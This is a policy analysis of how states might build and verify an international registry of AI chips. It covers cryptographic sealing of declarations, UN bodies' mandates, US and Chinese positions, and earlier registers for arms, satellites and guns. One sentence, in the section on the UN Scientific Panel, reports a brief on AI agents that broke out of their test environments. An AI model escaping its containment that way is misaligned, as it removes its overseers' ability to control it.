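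Washington would probably learn more from a Chinese declaration than Beijing would from an American one. Coe and Vaynman found that the United States, as the more open society, favoured inspections during the Cold War, while the Soviet Union resisted them. A rival could also use a declaration to do harm without a military attack. In Coe and Vaynman's model, sanctions count as a hostile response, and so would tighter export controls.

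Governments can reduce some of this risk before any agreement exists. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, such as advanced military hardware, so that inspectors who came to count chips would see little else.

### Publishing totals instead of sites

The simplest way to reveal less is to declare only a national total. Rivals would learn how many chips a country had, but not where they were or who used them. Inspectors could still compare the totals with production records to find large errors.

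If a country declares only its total number of chips, inspectors can't take a random sample, because they have no list of chips to look for. The total can also be sensitive. A country could declare a range instead, such as one to two million chips, but it could then hide up to a million chips without making a false statement.

### Sealing the declaration

A state can also commit to a full list now and reveal it piece by piece. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) describes such a scheme, designed for North Korea. The United States wanted a complete list of North Korea's nuclear sites, which would also have served as a list of targets if the talks had collapsed.

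The scheme relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short string of characters called a fingerprint. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, and changing a single letter produces a completely different one. If the hash function is sound, nobody can feasibly recover the text from its fingerprint or find a second text with the same fingerprint.

Suppose a country has ten declared data centres. It writes an entry for each, with the address and the number of chips, then publishes a fingerprint of each entry and keeps the entries secret. Before computing the fingerprints, it adds a long random number to each entry to stop a rival from guessing the contents by computing the fingerprint of every plausible address and quantity. It also adds a random number supplied by the inspectors, which proves that it didn't prepare the entry before receiving that number.

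The next step is to pick a random entry to open, because a country that chose for itself could pick a site where everything was in order. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, suggests that a state use publicly available random numbers to select the missile silos it must show to be empty, and that satellites check them. Suppose a similar draw for chips selects entry 7. The country reveals the entry, which lists 12,000 H100s at a certain address, and the random numbers used to make its fingerprint. The inspectors compute the fingerprint, confirm that it matches the published one, and go to count the chips.

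| | What the inspectors learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Entry 7 | The address, the number of chips, and that the country wrote the entry before the draw | Anything the entry leaves out, such as tenants |
| The other nine entries | That they exist and that the country can't alter them unnoticed | Their addresses and quantities |
| An eleventh site that the country left out | Nothing | Everything, including that it exists |

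If one of the ten entries is false, opening one at random has a 10% chance of exposing it, and opening five has a 50% chance. But each opening permanently reveals an address, so sealing the entries only slows disclosure. The country can reveal its sites as negotiations progress and keep the rest secret if the talks fail.

Parts of an entry can also be sealed separately and opened in stages. In the North Korean design, a site's type and location could be revealed first, and the quantities of weapons and nuclear material later. A chip registry could seal each serial number separately, so inspectors checking 300 chips out of 12,000 would see only those 300 serial numbers.

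Another tool is the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that hidden data obey a rule without revealing the data. In the system Perry and Zhukov (2025) describe in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, a state would use these proofs to show that each movement of a warhead complied with a treaty. A country with ten sealed data centres could similarly prove that the hidden quantities added up to its published total. This would confirm the arithmetic, but inspectors would still have to check that the chips existed.

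Because chips move, the country would have to update its list and seal each new version. Each new fingerprint can incorporate the previous one, which prevents anyone from changing an earlier list undetected. The two sides would also have to trust the hash function. Researchers have broken an older one, SHA-1, by producing two documents with the same fingerprint. Perry and Zhukov therefore combine an American function with a Russian one, so that the seal remains secure as long as either function does. A US–China registry could combine an American function with a Chinese one. Their team demonstrated a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

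A more basic difficulty is that a government must have a list before it can seal it. The American and Russian armed forces already keep databases of their warheads and have their own strong reasons to keep those databases accurate. No government appears to have anything similar for the chips on its territory. A government would first have to collect the figures from companies, and it would seal any mistakes in them along with the rest.

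### Proving that a site was left out

Opening all ten entries would not reveal the eleventh site, because a fingerprint commits a state only to what it wrote. Philippe and colleagues offer a partial remedy, which they illustrate with a map of North Korea divided into 151,200 cells, each about 1.9 by 1.4 kilometres. The government seals an entry for every cell, including the empty ones. It then combines the fingerprints in pairs, repeats this with the results until only one is left, and publishes that one. Outsiders can't tell from it how many sites there are. To open a cell, the government reveals its entry and the 18 intermediate fingerprints that connect it to the published one. A chip registry would need smaller cells in cities, where a cell of this size could contain several data centres.

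If a satellite photograph or an informant's tip made inspectors suspect a building, they could ask the government to open that building's cell. If the entry listed a data centre, they could inspect it later. If the cell was declared empty, they could demand a visit, and finding chips that had been there when the government sealed the list would prove the declaration false. A government that expected this would have a good reason to declare everything at the start. However, the method works only after somebody has grown suspicious, and asking about a particular building shows the other side what intelligence agencies have noticed.

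### Equipment that both sides have examined

Inspectors may also want to leave cameras, seals or meters in a data centre, and the host will worry about what else these devices record. China's complaint about possible backdoors in the H20 chip is an example of this fear. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says several countries would have to audit the equipment together to build confidence that it contains no backdoors.

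Joint auditing is much easier for simple devices than for AI chips. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. But a power meter or network monitor can use older, simpler electronics, which the two sides could test or even manufacture together. Harack and colleagues think engineers might be able to design and install such devices in as little as several months of focused work. Experts cited by the Scientific Advisory Board disagree widely about hardware that could check claims between rival states. The most optimistic expect production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think it is impossible.

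For military chips, Harack and colleagues suggest data centres in shipping containers, an idea they call highly speculative. Both sides would inspect a container and fit it with tamper sensors. The owner would then move it to a secret location, from which it would keep sending signed reports. In principle, a registry could then include military chips without listing their locations. But a rival might find a container by setting off an electromagnetic pulse and timing the sensors' reaction, and repairs could require taking the container back to the inspectors.

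### A data centre that both sides guard

The most ambitious remedy is a data centre that rivals build and guard together, preferably in a neutral country. Each side would send it encrypted data, and the computers would run only programs that both had examined. Only the results would leave the building. Harack and colleagues propose this mainly for checking what chips compute. A country would publish fingerprints of the work in its own data centres as it was done, and later reveal the work itself only inside the shared building, where a program would check it against the rules.

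A registry could use the same building for a simpler job. Members would submit their full lists, manufacturers would submit their production records, and a program would compare them. It might report that 2,140 chips appeared in the production records but on no member's list, without revealing where any of the others were. The members would have to agree on the questions in advance, because a government that could ask enough narrow questions could reconstruct a rival's list.

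The main doubt is whether anyone could secure such a building, which would hold both sides' secrets in one place. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that few institutions, if any, can withstand a sustained attack by the most capable states. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both rivals could trust "a tall order".

Harack and colleagues are nevertheless fairly optimistic. They conclude that states can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could probably do so without giving up their secrets after about five years of serious effort. They expect much less progress on AI-enabled weapons. Vaynman and Volpe are more pessimistic because they assume that inspectors would need to see the inner workings of AI systems. The shared data centre is meant to make that unnecessary, but nobody has built one that rival states trust. This disagreement matters less for a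 registry that only counts chips.

States could also give the full lists to an independent inspectorate, which would report only whether each member was complying. Coe and Vaynman think this would in principle remove the trade-off. In practice, both sides would have to trust that the inspectors were impartial and had not been infiltrated by an intelligence service. The UN inspections in Iraq give governments reason to doubt this.

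## Does any UN body have a mandate to work on AI chips?

No UN body has a mandate to keep a chip registry, write a standard for one or negotiate an agreement that includes one. There also appears to be no UN working group, resolution or formal proposal on chip registries or on reporting computing power. Several UN bodies work on AI, but their powers differ widely.

| Body | What it can do | What it could do about chips |
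|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Discuss | Put computing power on its agenda, for non-military AI only |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Assess research, without prescribing policy | Summarise the evidence on counting chips |
| Scientific Advisory Board | Advise | It has already described chip counts as something states could verify |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Agree voluntary technical standards | Standardise identifiers and record formats |
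| General Assembly's First Committee | Debate, and propose groups that negotiate | Propose a working group |
| Security Council | Make binding decisions, unless a permanent member vetoes them | Order declarations or inspections, in theory |

The Dialogue and the Panel deal only with non-military AI, while the First Committee deals with disarmament and security. A chip registry doesn't fit this division, because a complete count has to include both civilian and military chips. A registry's mandate would therefore probably have to come from the full General Assembly or the Security Council.

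### Two days of discussion a year

The General Assembly, in which all 193 member states vote, created the Global Dialogue in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), makes the Dialogue a platform for discussing international cooperation and sharing best practices. It meets once a year for up to two days. Two co-chairs choose the main topics and afterwards write a summary that doesn't commit any government.

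The resolution lists seven subjects for discussion. Only one mentions computing hardware, and its aim is to help developing countries build capacity in high-performance computing. A registry standard could arguably fall under two others: the compatibility of different approaches to AI governance and the transparency of AI systems. But the list doesn't include counting chips or checking declarations.

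Delegations from 163 countries came to the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists four themes on the agenda: the opportunities and implications of AI, the divide between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

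The co-chairs' summary reflects the governments' priority. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs saw convergence in four areas. The co-chairs mention computing power as one of the divides that determine which countries can develop and benefit from AI, and they call for investment and wider access to technology. They also favour "inclusive and interoperable approaches" to governance, which could include common standards. Verification isn't among the points of convergence, although Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, raised verification systems at a side event in Geneva, according to the G20 Interfaith Forum (2026).

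The Dialogue has therefore treated chips mainly as something most countries need more of. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) notes that advanced chips and computing infrastructure are concentrated in the United States and China. A registry would measure the gap between those two countries and the rest, but most delegations came to Geneva to ask for help closing it.

### A panel that can't ask for data

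Resolution 79/325 also created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may have the same nationality. They publish one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year and shorter thematic briefs. They assess existing research, and the resolution gives them no power to demand chip data from a government or company.

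The UN chose the members from more than 2,600 candidates. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom's *Ο ΟΗΕ διορίζει σαράντα διεθνείς επιστήμονες για την AI* (2026). Russia, China and America's European allies all voted in favour.

The Panel's first report, which it presented in Geneva, shows how much the Panel depends on outside estimates. Tanner and colleagues cite the report's finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Epoch AI, by contrast, attributes only about 5.5% of the world's frontier AI chips to China. The 15% figure measures computing power at large sites, while the 5.5% figure counts chips across all owners. Neither comes from official declarations, so nobody can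 say how much of the difference is error.

The Panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to make policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. They could still commission a brief on how well states can count chips. The first brief, in September 2026, covered AI agents that had broken out of their test environments. The Panel has also planned briefs on the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work.

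### The advisers who did write about counting chips

*Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief the UN Scientific Advisory Board published in June 2025, is the closest any UN body has come to a chip registry. It lists the total number of AI chips in use and the location of AI capacity among the things states could verify. The board thinks some checks on the amount and location of computing power are possible now or will be in the near future. Checking a model's inner workings is much harder, because even its developers don't understand them well enough.

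The Board also describes a system for reporting large training runs. Before training a highly capable model, a developer would notify its government or a designated international body. The company supplying the computing power would confirm this notification before giving the developer access to a large cluster. Governments could later add a licence, so that only certified developers could use such clusters. The Board compares this to existing duties on airlines to check passenger lists and on banks to check their customers' identities.

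This system would record training runs rather than chips, and it works best when the developer and the supplier are different companies. Google trains models in its own data centres on chips it designed, so it would be confirming its own notification. A chip registry would help because an inspector who knew how many chips Google had could ask how Google was using all of them.

The Board judges the reporting system technically feasible but does not address the political obstacles. Experts disagree widely about verification hardware inside chips, so the Board suggests starting with self-reporting, which is also how a registry would begin, or with cryptographic records that are hard to falsify.

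The brief has no official force. Its disclaimer says that its views don't necessarily reflect those of the United Nations, and a second disclaimer covers its recommendations. It also doesn't independently confirm the research on chip verification, because Mauricio Baker, Aaron Scher and Benjamin Harack, whose proposals for verifying AI agreements overlap with the brief, took part in its expert roundtable. The brief is better evidence of what specialists in this field think than of what governments might accept.

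### Technical standards at the ITU

The ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, has a more suitable kind of mandate because its study groups write technical standards that governments and companies can adopt voluntarily. A registry would need common formats for identifying chips and exchanging records, and a body like the ITU could write them without deciding who should own chips or what the chips may compute.

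The ITU's recent AI work has other aims. For example, Tanner and colleagues mention a July 2026 workshop based on benchmarking by its Study Group 21. There is no sign of an ITU group working on chip identifiers or location verification, and any such group would have to compete with standards bodies outside the UN.

*Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who heads the ITU, has argued that standards can turn broad commitments on AI safety into practical requirements. A registry standard would do this if governments first made the commitment. Without that commitment, the ITU could define the fields in a record, but companies would have no duty to fill them in.

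The ITU also hosts policy discussions. The *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025) summarises an ITU meeting with participants from around 170 countries, separate from the General Assembly's Dialogue. In July 2026 the ITU launched the AI for Good Global Commission, whose roughly 44 members include several heads of state or government and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The Commission could be a useful place to ask chipmakers what records they would share, but at its first meeting it gave priority to the 2.2 billion people who are still offline.

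### The First Committee and military AI

The First Committee's discussions of AI in the military domain have led to a modest process. Resolution 80/58 provides for informal exchanges among states and a written factual summary, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. States met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) calls this the first such gathering under UN auspices.

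Some of the states whose participation matters most opposed even that. The General Assembly adopted the resolution by 167 votes to five. According to the United Nations, the United States and Russia voted against it, along with Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) suggests that the exchanges could lead to a more permanent forum, but warns that the great powers' reluctance to make rules together will make this difficult.

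The First Committee can propose groups with more ambitious mandates, and its work on cyber security has led to a permanent UN mechanism. Its remit also allows it to propose a group on military computing. But that group would have to decide whether to cover civilian chips too, and a registry of military chips alone would be the most sensitive place to start.

The separate talks on autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, show that even an established process can move slowly. The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any party can block an agreement. In November 2026 the parties agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

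The General Assembly can avoid that kind of veto by voting, as it did when it approved the Panel over American objections. But a registry, unlike a scientific panel, can't work without its opponents' help. If the United States stayed out, the registry would be missing the country with about three-quarters of the computing power at the largest known sites.

### What the Security Council could order

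The Security Council can impose obligations on every UN member, and it created the weapons inspections in Iraq. It could in principle require states to declare their AI chips. But the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto its decisions, so it can't impose a registry on the United States or China, the two countries that would matter most.

The Security Council has held meetings on AI every year since 2023. On 23 September 2026 it held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France, which organised the meeting, argued that AI was making it easier to obtain knowledge useful for cyber, biological and chemical attacks. That would bring AI within the Council's responsibility for international security.

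The AI companies asked for more than most governments did. OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed evaluation and verification systems for states, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). But this was a briefing, and companies can't give the Council a mandate. The two governments that could have done most to support a mandate disagreed about whether the UN should govern AI at all.

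### Washington rejects UN governance and Beijing supports it

The United States let the General Assembly adopt resolution 79/325 by consensus in August 2025. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* recounts that a month later, the day before the Dialogue's launch, the United States opposed international governance of AI at a Security Council debate. At the February 2026 vote on the Panel's members, the American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel a serious overreach of the UN's mandate. *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا*, in the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News, reports that she also refused to cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

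The American position has only become firmer. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a summit in New Delhi that month, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). In September, President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*. The next day, Kratsios told the Security Council that governments should build their own expertise and share best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

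This policy rules out UN inspectors in American data centres for now, but probably not every form of cooperation on chip records. The United States is supporting an international tracking project outside the UN, through a US-led partnership on technology supply chains called Pax Silica. Tanner and colleagues describe plans for a platform that would document the origin of semiconductor shipments and connect to customs and port systems, starting with a pilot in Panama. Washington therefore seems to object mainly to who controls the tracking.

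China takes the opposite view of the UN. In November 2026 its ambassador, Fu Cong, called the organisation the "main channel" for global technology governance, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) reports that in September he urged countries to coordinate their technical standards for AI. His September appeal is the most encouraging Chinese statement for a registry standard, though he wasn't talking about chips.

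Fu's November speech also criticised governments for stretching the concept of national security and putting up technological barriers. Beijing would presumably make the same criticism of a UN registry that helped Washington enforce export controls. Supporting the UN has required little of China so far, because none of the bodies it has backed can demand figures on its computing power. China has also founded its own organization outside the UN, the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

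The latest UN vote on AI shows how the two countries' allies line up, though it is easy to misread. In late November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved a Russian draft affirming the UN's role in discussing non-military AI. China, India and Brazil voted in favour, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The draft passed by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The General Assembly was due to take a final vote in December.

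Many of the 57 countries that voted no weren't rejecting a role for the UN. Canada, Australia and New Zealand objected mainly to the procedure, and the European Union complained that the draft would influence a separate review of UN digital policy before substantive discussions began. Norway also voted no, although its prime minister had helped launch a call for a new international AI institution two months earlier.

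That call, by the leaders of Finland and Norway, asks UN members to explore an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states" when models reach certain capabilities. An institution with those powers could also oversee a chip registry, though the call is about models. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) lists the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates among the call's supporters. The Netherlands is home to ASML, and the other two import many chips, so the call has some support along the supply chain. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) notes that the United States and China are not among the supporters.

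Taiwan presents another difficulty because it isn't a UN member and China opposes its participation in UN bodies as a state. Yet TSMC's production records would be the best check on what other countries declared. A UN registry might have to get those figures directly from TSMC or from its customers, such as Nvidia. Pax Silica dealt with a similar problem by having Taiwan endorse its principles in a separate statement.

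### Accascina's criticism

In a July 2026 essay for PassBlue, Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, argues that the UN wrongly limits its work on AI to the "demand side", meaning how people use AI and what it does to them. He says the UN has no real presence on the "supply side", where companies develop and release the most advanced models. No multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work or evaluate a training run.

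He thinks this gap will be hard to close later. Governments and AI companies are already making their own arrangements, and new decisions will tend to build on them. His example is an American order that took Anthropic's most capable model offline worldwide. Two weeks later, the Commerce Department let about a hundred American institutions use it, although the technology affects people everywhere.

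Accascina proposes starting with a small UN unit that evaluates AI models. The UN could build it from existing resources, such as its International Computing Centre, as part of its current reform programme. AI companies already let British and American government institutes test their models under voluntary agreements, and he would invite them to let the UN do so too. He acknowledges that the United States and China show little interest in opening their laboratories, but notes that an international nuclear agency also looked politically impossible in 1953, four years before the IAEA began work.

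His description of the UN largely fits how it has treated chips. The Geneva co-chairs described computing power as something countries lack, while the brief on verifying computing power came from advisers who don't speak for the UN. Counting chips would also be an easier supply-side task than testing models, because it requires much less access to company secrets.

The best reply is that the UN has little influence over production and should concentrate on what it can do. Nighat Dad, who has served on a UN panel on AI, told Stokel-Walker that a few companies and their host governments control whether AI development slows down, but that the UN can make sure the rest of the world isn't just "the track that the AI race is run on". Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, said that governments should handle whatever they can at national level and the UN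 should focus on cross-border problems. She suggested sharing information about AI incidents.

Accascina's own example strengthens this reply. If Washington can take a model offline with an export-control order, it can probably also stop a company from giving a UN unit access to its models or chip records. The IAEA comparison has a similar limit because, in his account, the agency came about after both superpowers had decided they preferred to see what the other was doing. A UN unit could prepare for such a decision, but the major powers would still have to make it.

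Schüür's test doesn't clearly count against a registry, though, because one country can't track chips across borders by itself. Malaysia, for example, had to ask Washington who was importing them. The reply is therefore a good reason to doubt that the UN can start a registry without the main owners, but a weaker reason to think the subject is outside its proper role.

### How the mandates could change

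The next opportunity is the second Global Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Under resolution 79/325, its co-chairs must also consult governments and try to agree "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, during the General Assembly session that begins in September 2027. At that review, member states may also decide whether to continue or change the mandates of the Dialogue and the Panel.

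One co-chair is from Saint Kitts and Nevis and the other is from South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. South Korea is a major producer of memory for AI chips, so it has a lot at stake in any supply chain rules. A government that wanted a registry could ask the co-chairs to make measuring computing power one of the priorities. Even if they agreed, the registry would need a mandate that also covered military chips.

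Funding also limits the Dialogue and the Panel, which have to rely on the UN's existing resources and voluntary contributions. EconoTimes reported that Zambia abstained in November because poorer countries had no secured funding to take part in the next session. A registry with inspectors would need a far larger and more dependable budget.

Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped create the Dialogue and the Panel, told Stokel-Walker that states could give the two bodies more power only at the review. He also said that any member state can introduce a new resolution at any time, as the United States did with the first UN resolution on AI. A majority could therefore set up a working group to draft a registry standard without waiting for the review, but the resolution wouldn't oblige any country to declare its chips.

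## What happened when UN working groups built registers before?

If a majority created a working group on chips, it would follow a procedure that governments have used versions of to set up a register of arms transfers, a register of satellites, rules for tracing guns, and a directory of officials to contact during a cyberattack. All four still operate, but none allows inspectors to check what a government has reported, and only the satellite register is backed by a treaty.

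### How a working group reaches a decision

The process starts with a General Assembly resolution that sets the topic, the deadline and how the group will make decisions. One option is a group of 15 to 20 governmental experts, nominated by governments. According to ICT4Peace (2026), a Geneva foundation, the experts normally study a problem in private for a couple of years and produce a report if they can all agree on one. The other option is an open-ended working group, which any UN member may join.

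The General Assembly created its latest open-ended working group on cyber security in December 2020, although the United States and many of its allies voted against. The resolution required the group to act by consensus, according to the group's final report, the United Nations' *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2025). Over 11 sessions, the chair circulated drafts, UN officials collected governments' written views, and delegations argued over the wording. At the end, the chair asked whether anyone objected, and nobody did, which is all that consensus requires. Governments with reservations recorded them in a compendium that the United Nations (2025) published separately. The General Assembly then endorsed the report in resolution 80/16, and UNODA continued to run the directory that the group had set up.

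A majority can therefore start a group without the United States or China, but the group can't produce anything if either objects.

Consensus also gives each state control over smaller matters. The cyber group's permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, first met on 30 and 31 March 2026, and its members confirmed that all decisions would need consensus. They then failed to agree on the agenda for their July meeting. Iran and Russia wanted one item to follow an earlier agreement more closely, and the European Union and Canada refused, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*. Russia also insisted that members choose the leaders of the thematic groups by consensus. Mexico replied that consensus "should not be interpreted as a veto", as Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026) records. The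 July meeting went ahead with an agenda item that cited the earlier agreement.

Companies can attend the Global Mechanism's main sessions only if no state objects. If one does, the chair consults governments for up to three months, and the company is excluded unless they all agree to admit it. It can still send written comments. Under the same rule, one government could exclude Nvidia or TSMC from a working group on chips, even though a registry would depend on their records.

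Chile defended consensus at the March meeting, arguing that it makes agreements easier to carry out, according to Digital Watch's *2nd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026). The argument fits a registry, because a government that lost the vote could ignore the registry.

### The register of arms transfers

Before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, it had bought large quantities of weapons from many countries, and no public record showed the whole build-up. The General Assembly responded in December 1991 by creating the UN Register of Conventional Arms. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, the register's information can serve as an early warning and leave time for diplomacy. An expert panel worked out the procedures in 1992, and the first reports were due in April 1993, only 16 months after the resolution.

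The Register has seven categories: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles with their launchers. Each year governments report how many items in each category they exported and imported, and to or from which countries. A government with nothing to report can file a "nil" return, or a three-year one if it expects no transfers in that time. Three-year nil returns would also suit a chip registry, since many states have few or no AI chips.

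All reporting is voluntary. The General Assembly asks every state to report its transfers, but asks for its total holdings and its purchases from domestic factories only if it is "in a position to do so". A country that imports all its tanks therefore reveals most of its arsenal over time, while one that builds its own can reveal very little. Governments without arms industries have complained about this since the 1990s. A chip registry that recorded only exports and imports would likewise miss the chips that the United States and China make for themselves.

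Participation in the Register peaked at 126 states in the early 2000s. According to UNODA (2026), 71 states took part in 2024 and 75, or about 39% of UN members, in 2025. The count understates the Register's coverage, because most of the big exporters have reported for most of its history, so many deals appear even when the buyer files nothing. Still, a 40% drop from the peak is a poor result for a form that takes a small team a few days a year. UNODA partly blames "reporting fatigue". Members of the Arms Trade Treaty, a later agreement that regulates arms exports, have to file similar reports, and can now tick a box to let UNODA use the same report for both.

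China reported to the Register from the beginning but stopped in 1998 because the United States had begun to list its arms sales to Taiwan. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and did not want a UN document to treat it as a separate buyer. China resumed reporting in 2007, after the United States had stopped including those sales. A dispute over one line in another country's report therefore kept a major arms exporter from reporting for nine years. Taiwan would appear far more often in a chip registry because TSMC is based there.

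The register was voluntary, and even in this serious political dispute, no panel ruled on whether the American entries were proper and China faced no penalty for leaving. That made it easy for China to return. The United States gave up little, because it still published its sales to Taiwan at home.

### Keeping the categories up to date

A group of governmental experts reviews the Register about every three years. These groups have made useful technical changes. The 2003 group, for example, lowered the minimum calibre for artillery from 100 to 75 millimetres and added portable anti-aircraft missiles, which terrorists could use against airliners.

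The groups have been much slower to widen the Register's scope. They discussed small arms, such as rifles and machine guns, from 2000 onwards, but none recommended that governments report them alongside the seven categories until 2016. That year's group recommended it on a trial basis, according to its report to the United Nations. In its latest resolution on the subject, from December 2025, the General Assembly still requested information on small arms only from states in a position to provide it. During a First Committee debate that year, one delegation said it was sceptical of widening the Register because governments had already used it for other purposes, including to work out the terms of arms embargoes.

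Chips change much faster than tanks, so if states had to agree by consensus every three years on a list of models, the newest and most powerful chips would often be missing. A TPP threshold would cover new models automatically, although the experts would still need to revise the number occasionally. The complaint about embargoes would presumably return, since the United States already uses chip records to enforce its export controls.

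Nobody checks the reports, but UNODA publishes them in an online database, where outsiders can compare an exporter's figures with the importer's. If Germany reports sending 20 tanks to a country that reports receiving 12, the cause may be innocent, because one government may count tanks when it issues the licence and the other when they arrive. A chip standard could avoid many such mismatches by defining the moment of transfer and by using serial numbers, which would show which items were in dispute.

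### The register of satellites

The satellite register began as a voluntary arrangement. In December 1961 the General Assembly asked countries that launched objects into orbit to inform the UN, and the register opened the following year. It became more important after treaties in 1967 and 1972 made states liable for damage their space objects cause, because a country hit by falling debris can't claim compensation unless it knows whose satellite it was.

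The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, which works by consensus, spent several years drafting a convention to make registration compulsory. Its members disagreed about whether every satellite should carry an identifying mark. Supporters thought a mark would help trace debris, while the United States and others argued that it might not survive re-entry and would raise costs. They compromised by requiring a state to report a mark only if it had used one. The Registration Convention opened for signature in January 1975 and entered into force in September 1976.

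Each member has to keep a national register and send certain facts to the UN. Most have a rough equivalent for chips.

| Required for a satellite | Rough equivalent for chips |
|---|---|
| Launching state or states | State that hosts the data centre |
| Designator or registration number | Serial number or other identifier |
| Date and place of launch | Date and place of installation |
| Basic orbit | Current address |
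| General function | General purpose of the site |

The convention asks for this information "as soon as practicable" and sets no fixed deadline. Even so, the *United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space* reported in July 2025 that governments had registered about 88% of everything launched into orbit or beyond. UNOOSA, the UN's space office, keeps the register and publishes the entries. States outside the convention can still register objects under the older resolution.

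Satellites are much easier to count than chips, which makes 88% a doubtful target for a chip registry. Anyone with good radar or telescopes can see a satellite, and the US military publishes a catalogue of most objects in orbit. UNOOSA's online index also lets governments look up which objects are unregistered. A state that left out a satellite would therefore hide very little. No comparable outside list exists for chips, so nobody could calculate a chip registry's coverage with the same confidence. A registry that missed 12% of Epoch AI's estimated 20.2 million chips would leave out about 2.4 million.

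Governments also benefit from registering satellites, because under the 1967 treaty the state that registers an object keeps jurisdiction and control over it in space. Chip owners already have their rights under national law, so a chip registry would need another benefit, such as easier export licences or a deposit like the one *OHGOOD* proposes.

Military satellites are in the register too, mostly with uninformative descriptions. The Soviet Union registered many spy satellites with the stated purpose of investigating the upper atmosphere and outer space. The United States has used a similarly broad phrase about practical applications of space technology. Rivals accepted these entries because they could see the orbits and had other ways to guess the purpose. A chip registry could similarly record military chips without their purpose, but it would still have to include a location or a total.

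The convention has no procedure for sales of satellites. It assumes that the state that launched an object remains responsible for it, so the register can name the wrong supervisor for a satellite sold in orbit to a company in another country. In 2007 the General Assembly recommended that states report such changes, but did not require them to. Chips are sold much more often, so a registry standard that didn't cover sales from the start would soon be out of date.

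The satellite register's workload has grown with commercial launches. UNOOSA (2026) counted a record 2,636 new registrations in 2025. Its project to improve registration began with interviews of governments in 2023 and led to a guide to good practice in September 2025. Epoch AI's count of existing chips is more than 7,000 times the number of satellite registrations in 2025, which is a strong argument for leaving individual chips in national registers and sending the UN one entry per data centre. The UN register would then probably have no more than about 30,000 entries, even with small sites included.

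### Marking guns and leaving the records at home

The International Tracing Instrument, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2005, sets common rules for marking small arms, keeping records of them and answering questions about them, but it has no central register. Those rules make it the closest precedent for the parts of a registry standard that deal with identifiers.

The process began with a 2001 UN conference on the illicit gun trade. A group of governmental experts found in 2003 that an international instrument was feasible, and the General Assembly then created an open-ended working group to negotiate one. The group met for three two-week sessions and finished in June 2005. Many Latin American, African and European governments wanted a binding treaty that also covered ammunition. The United States and others opposed a treaty, and the group settled for a political commitment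 that covers only weapons.

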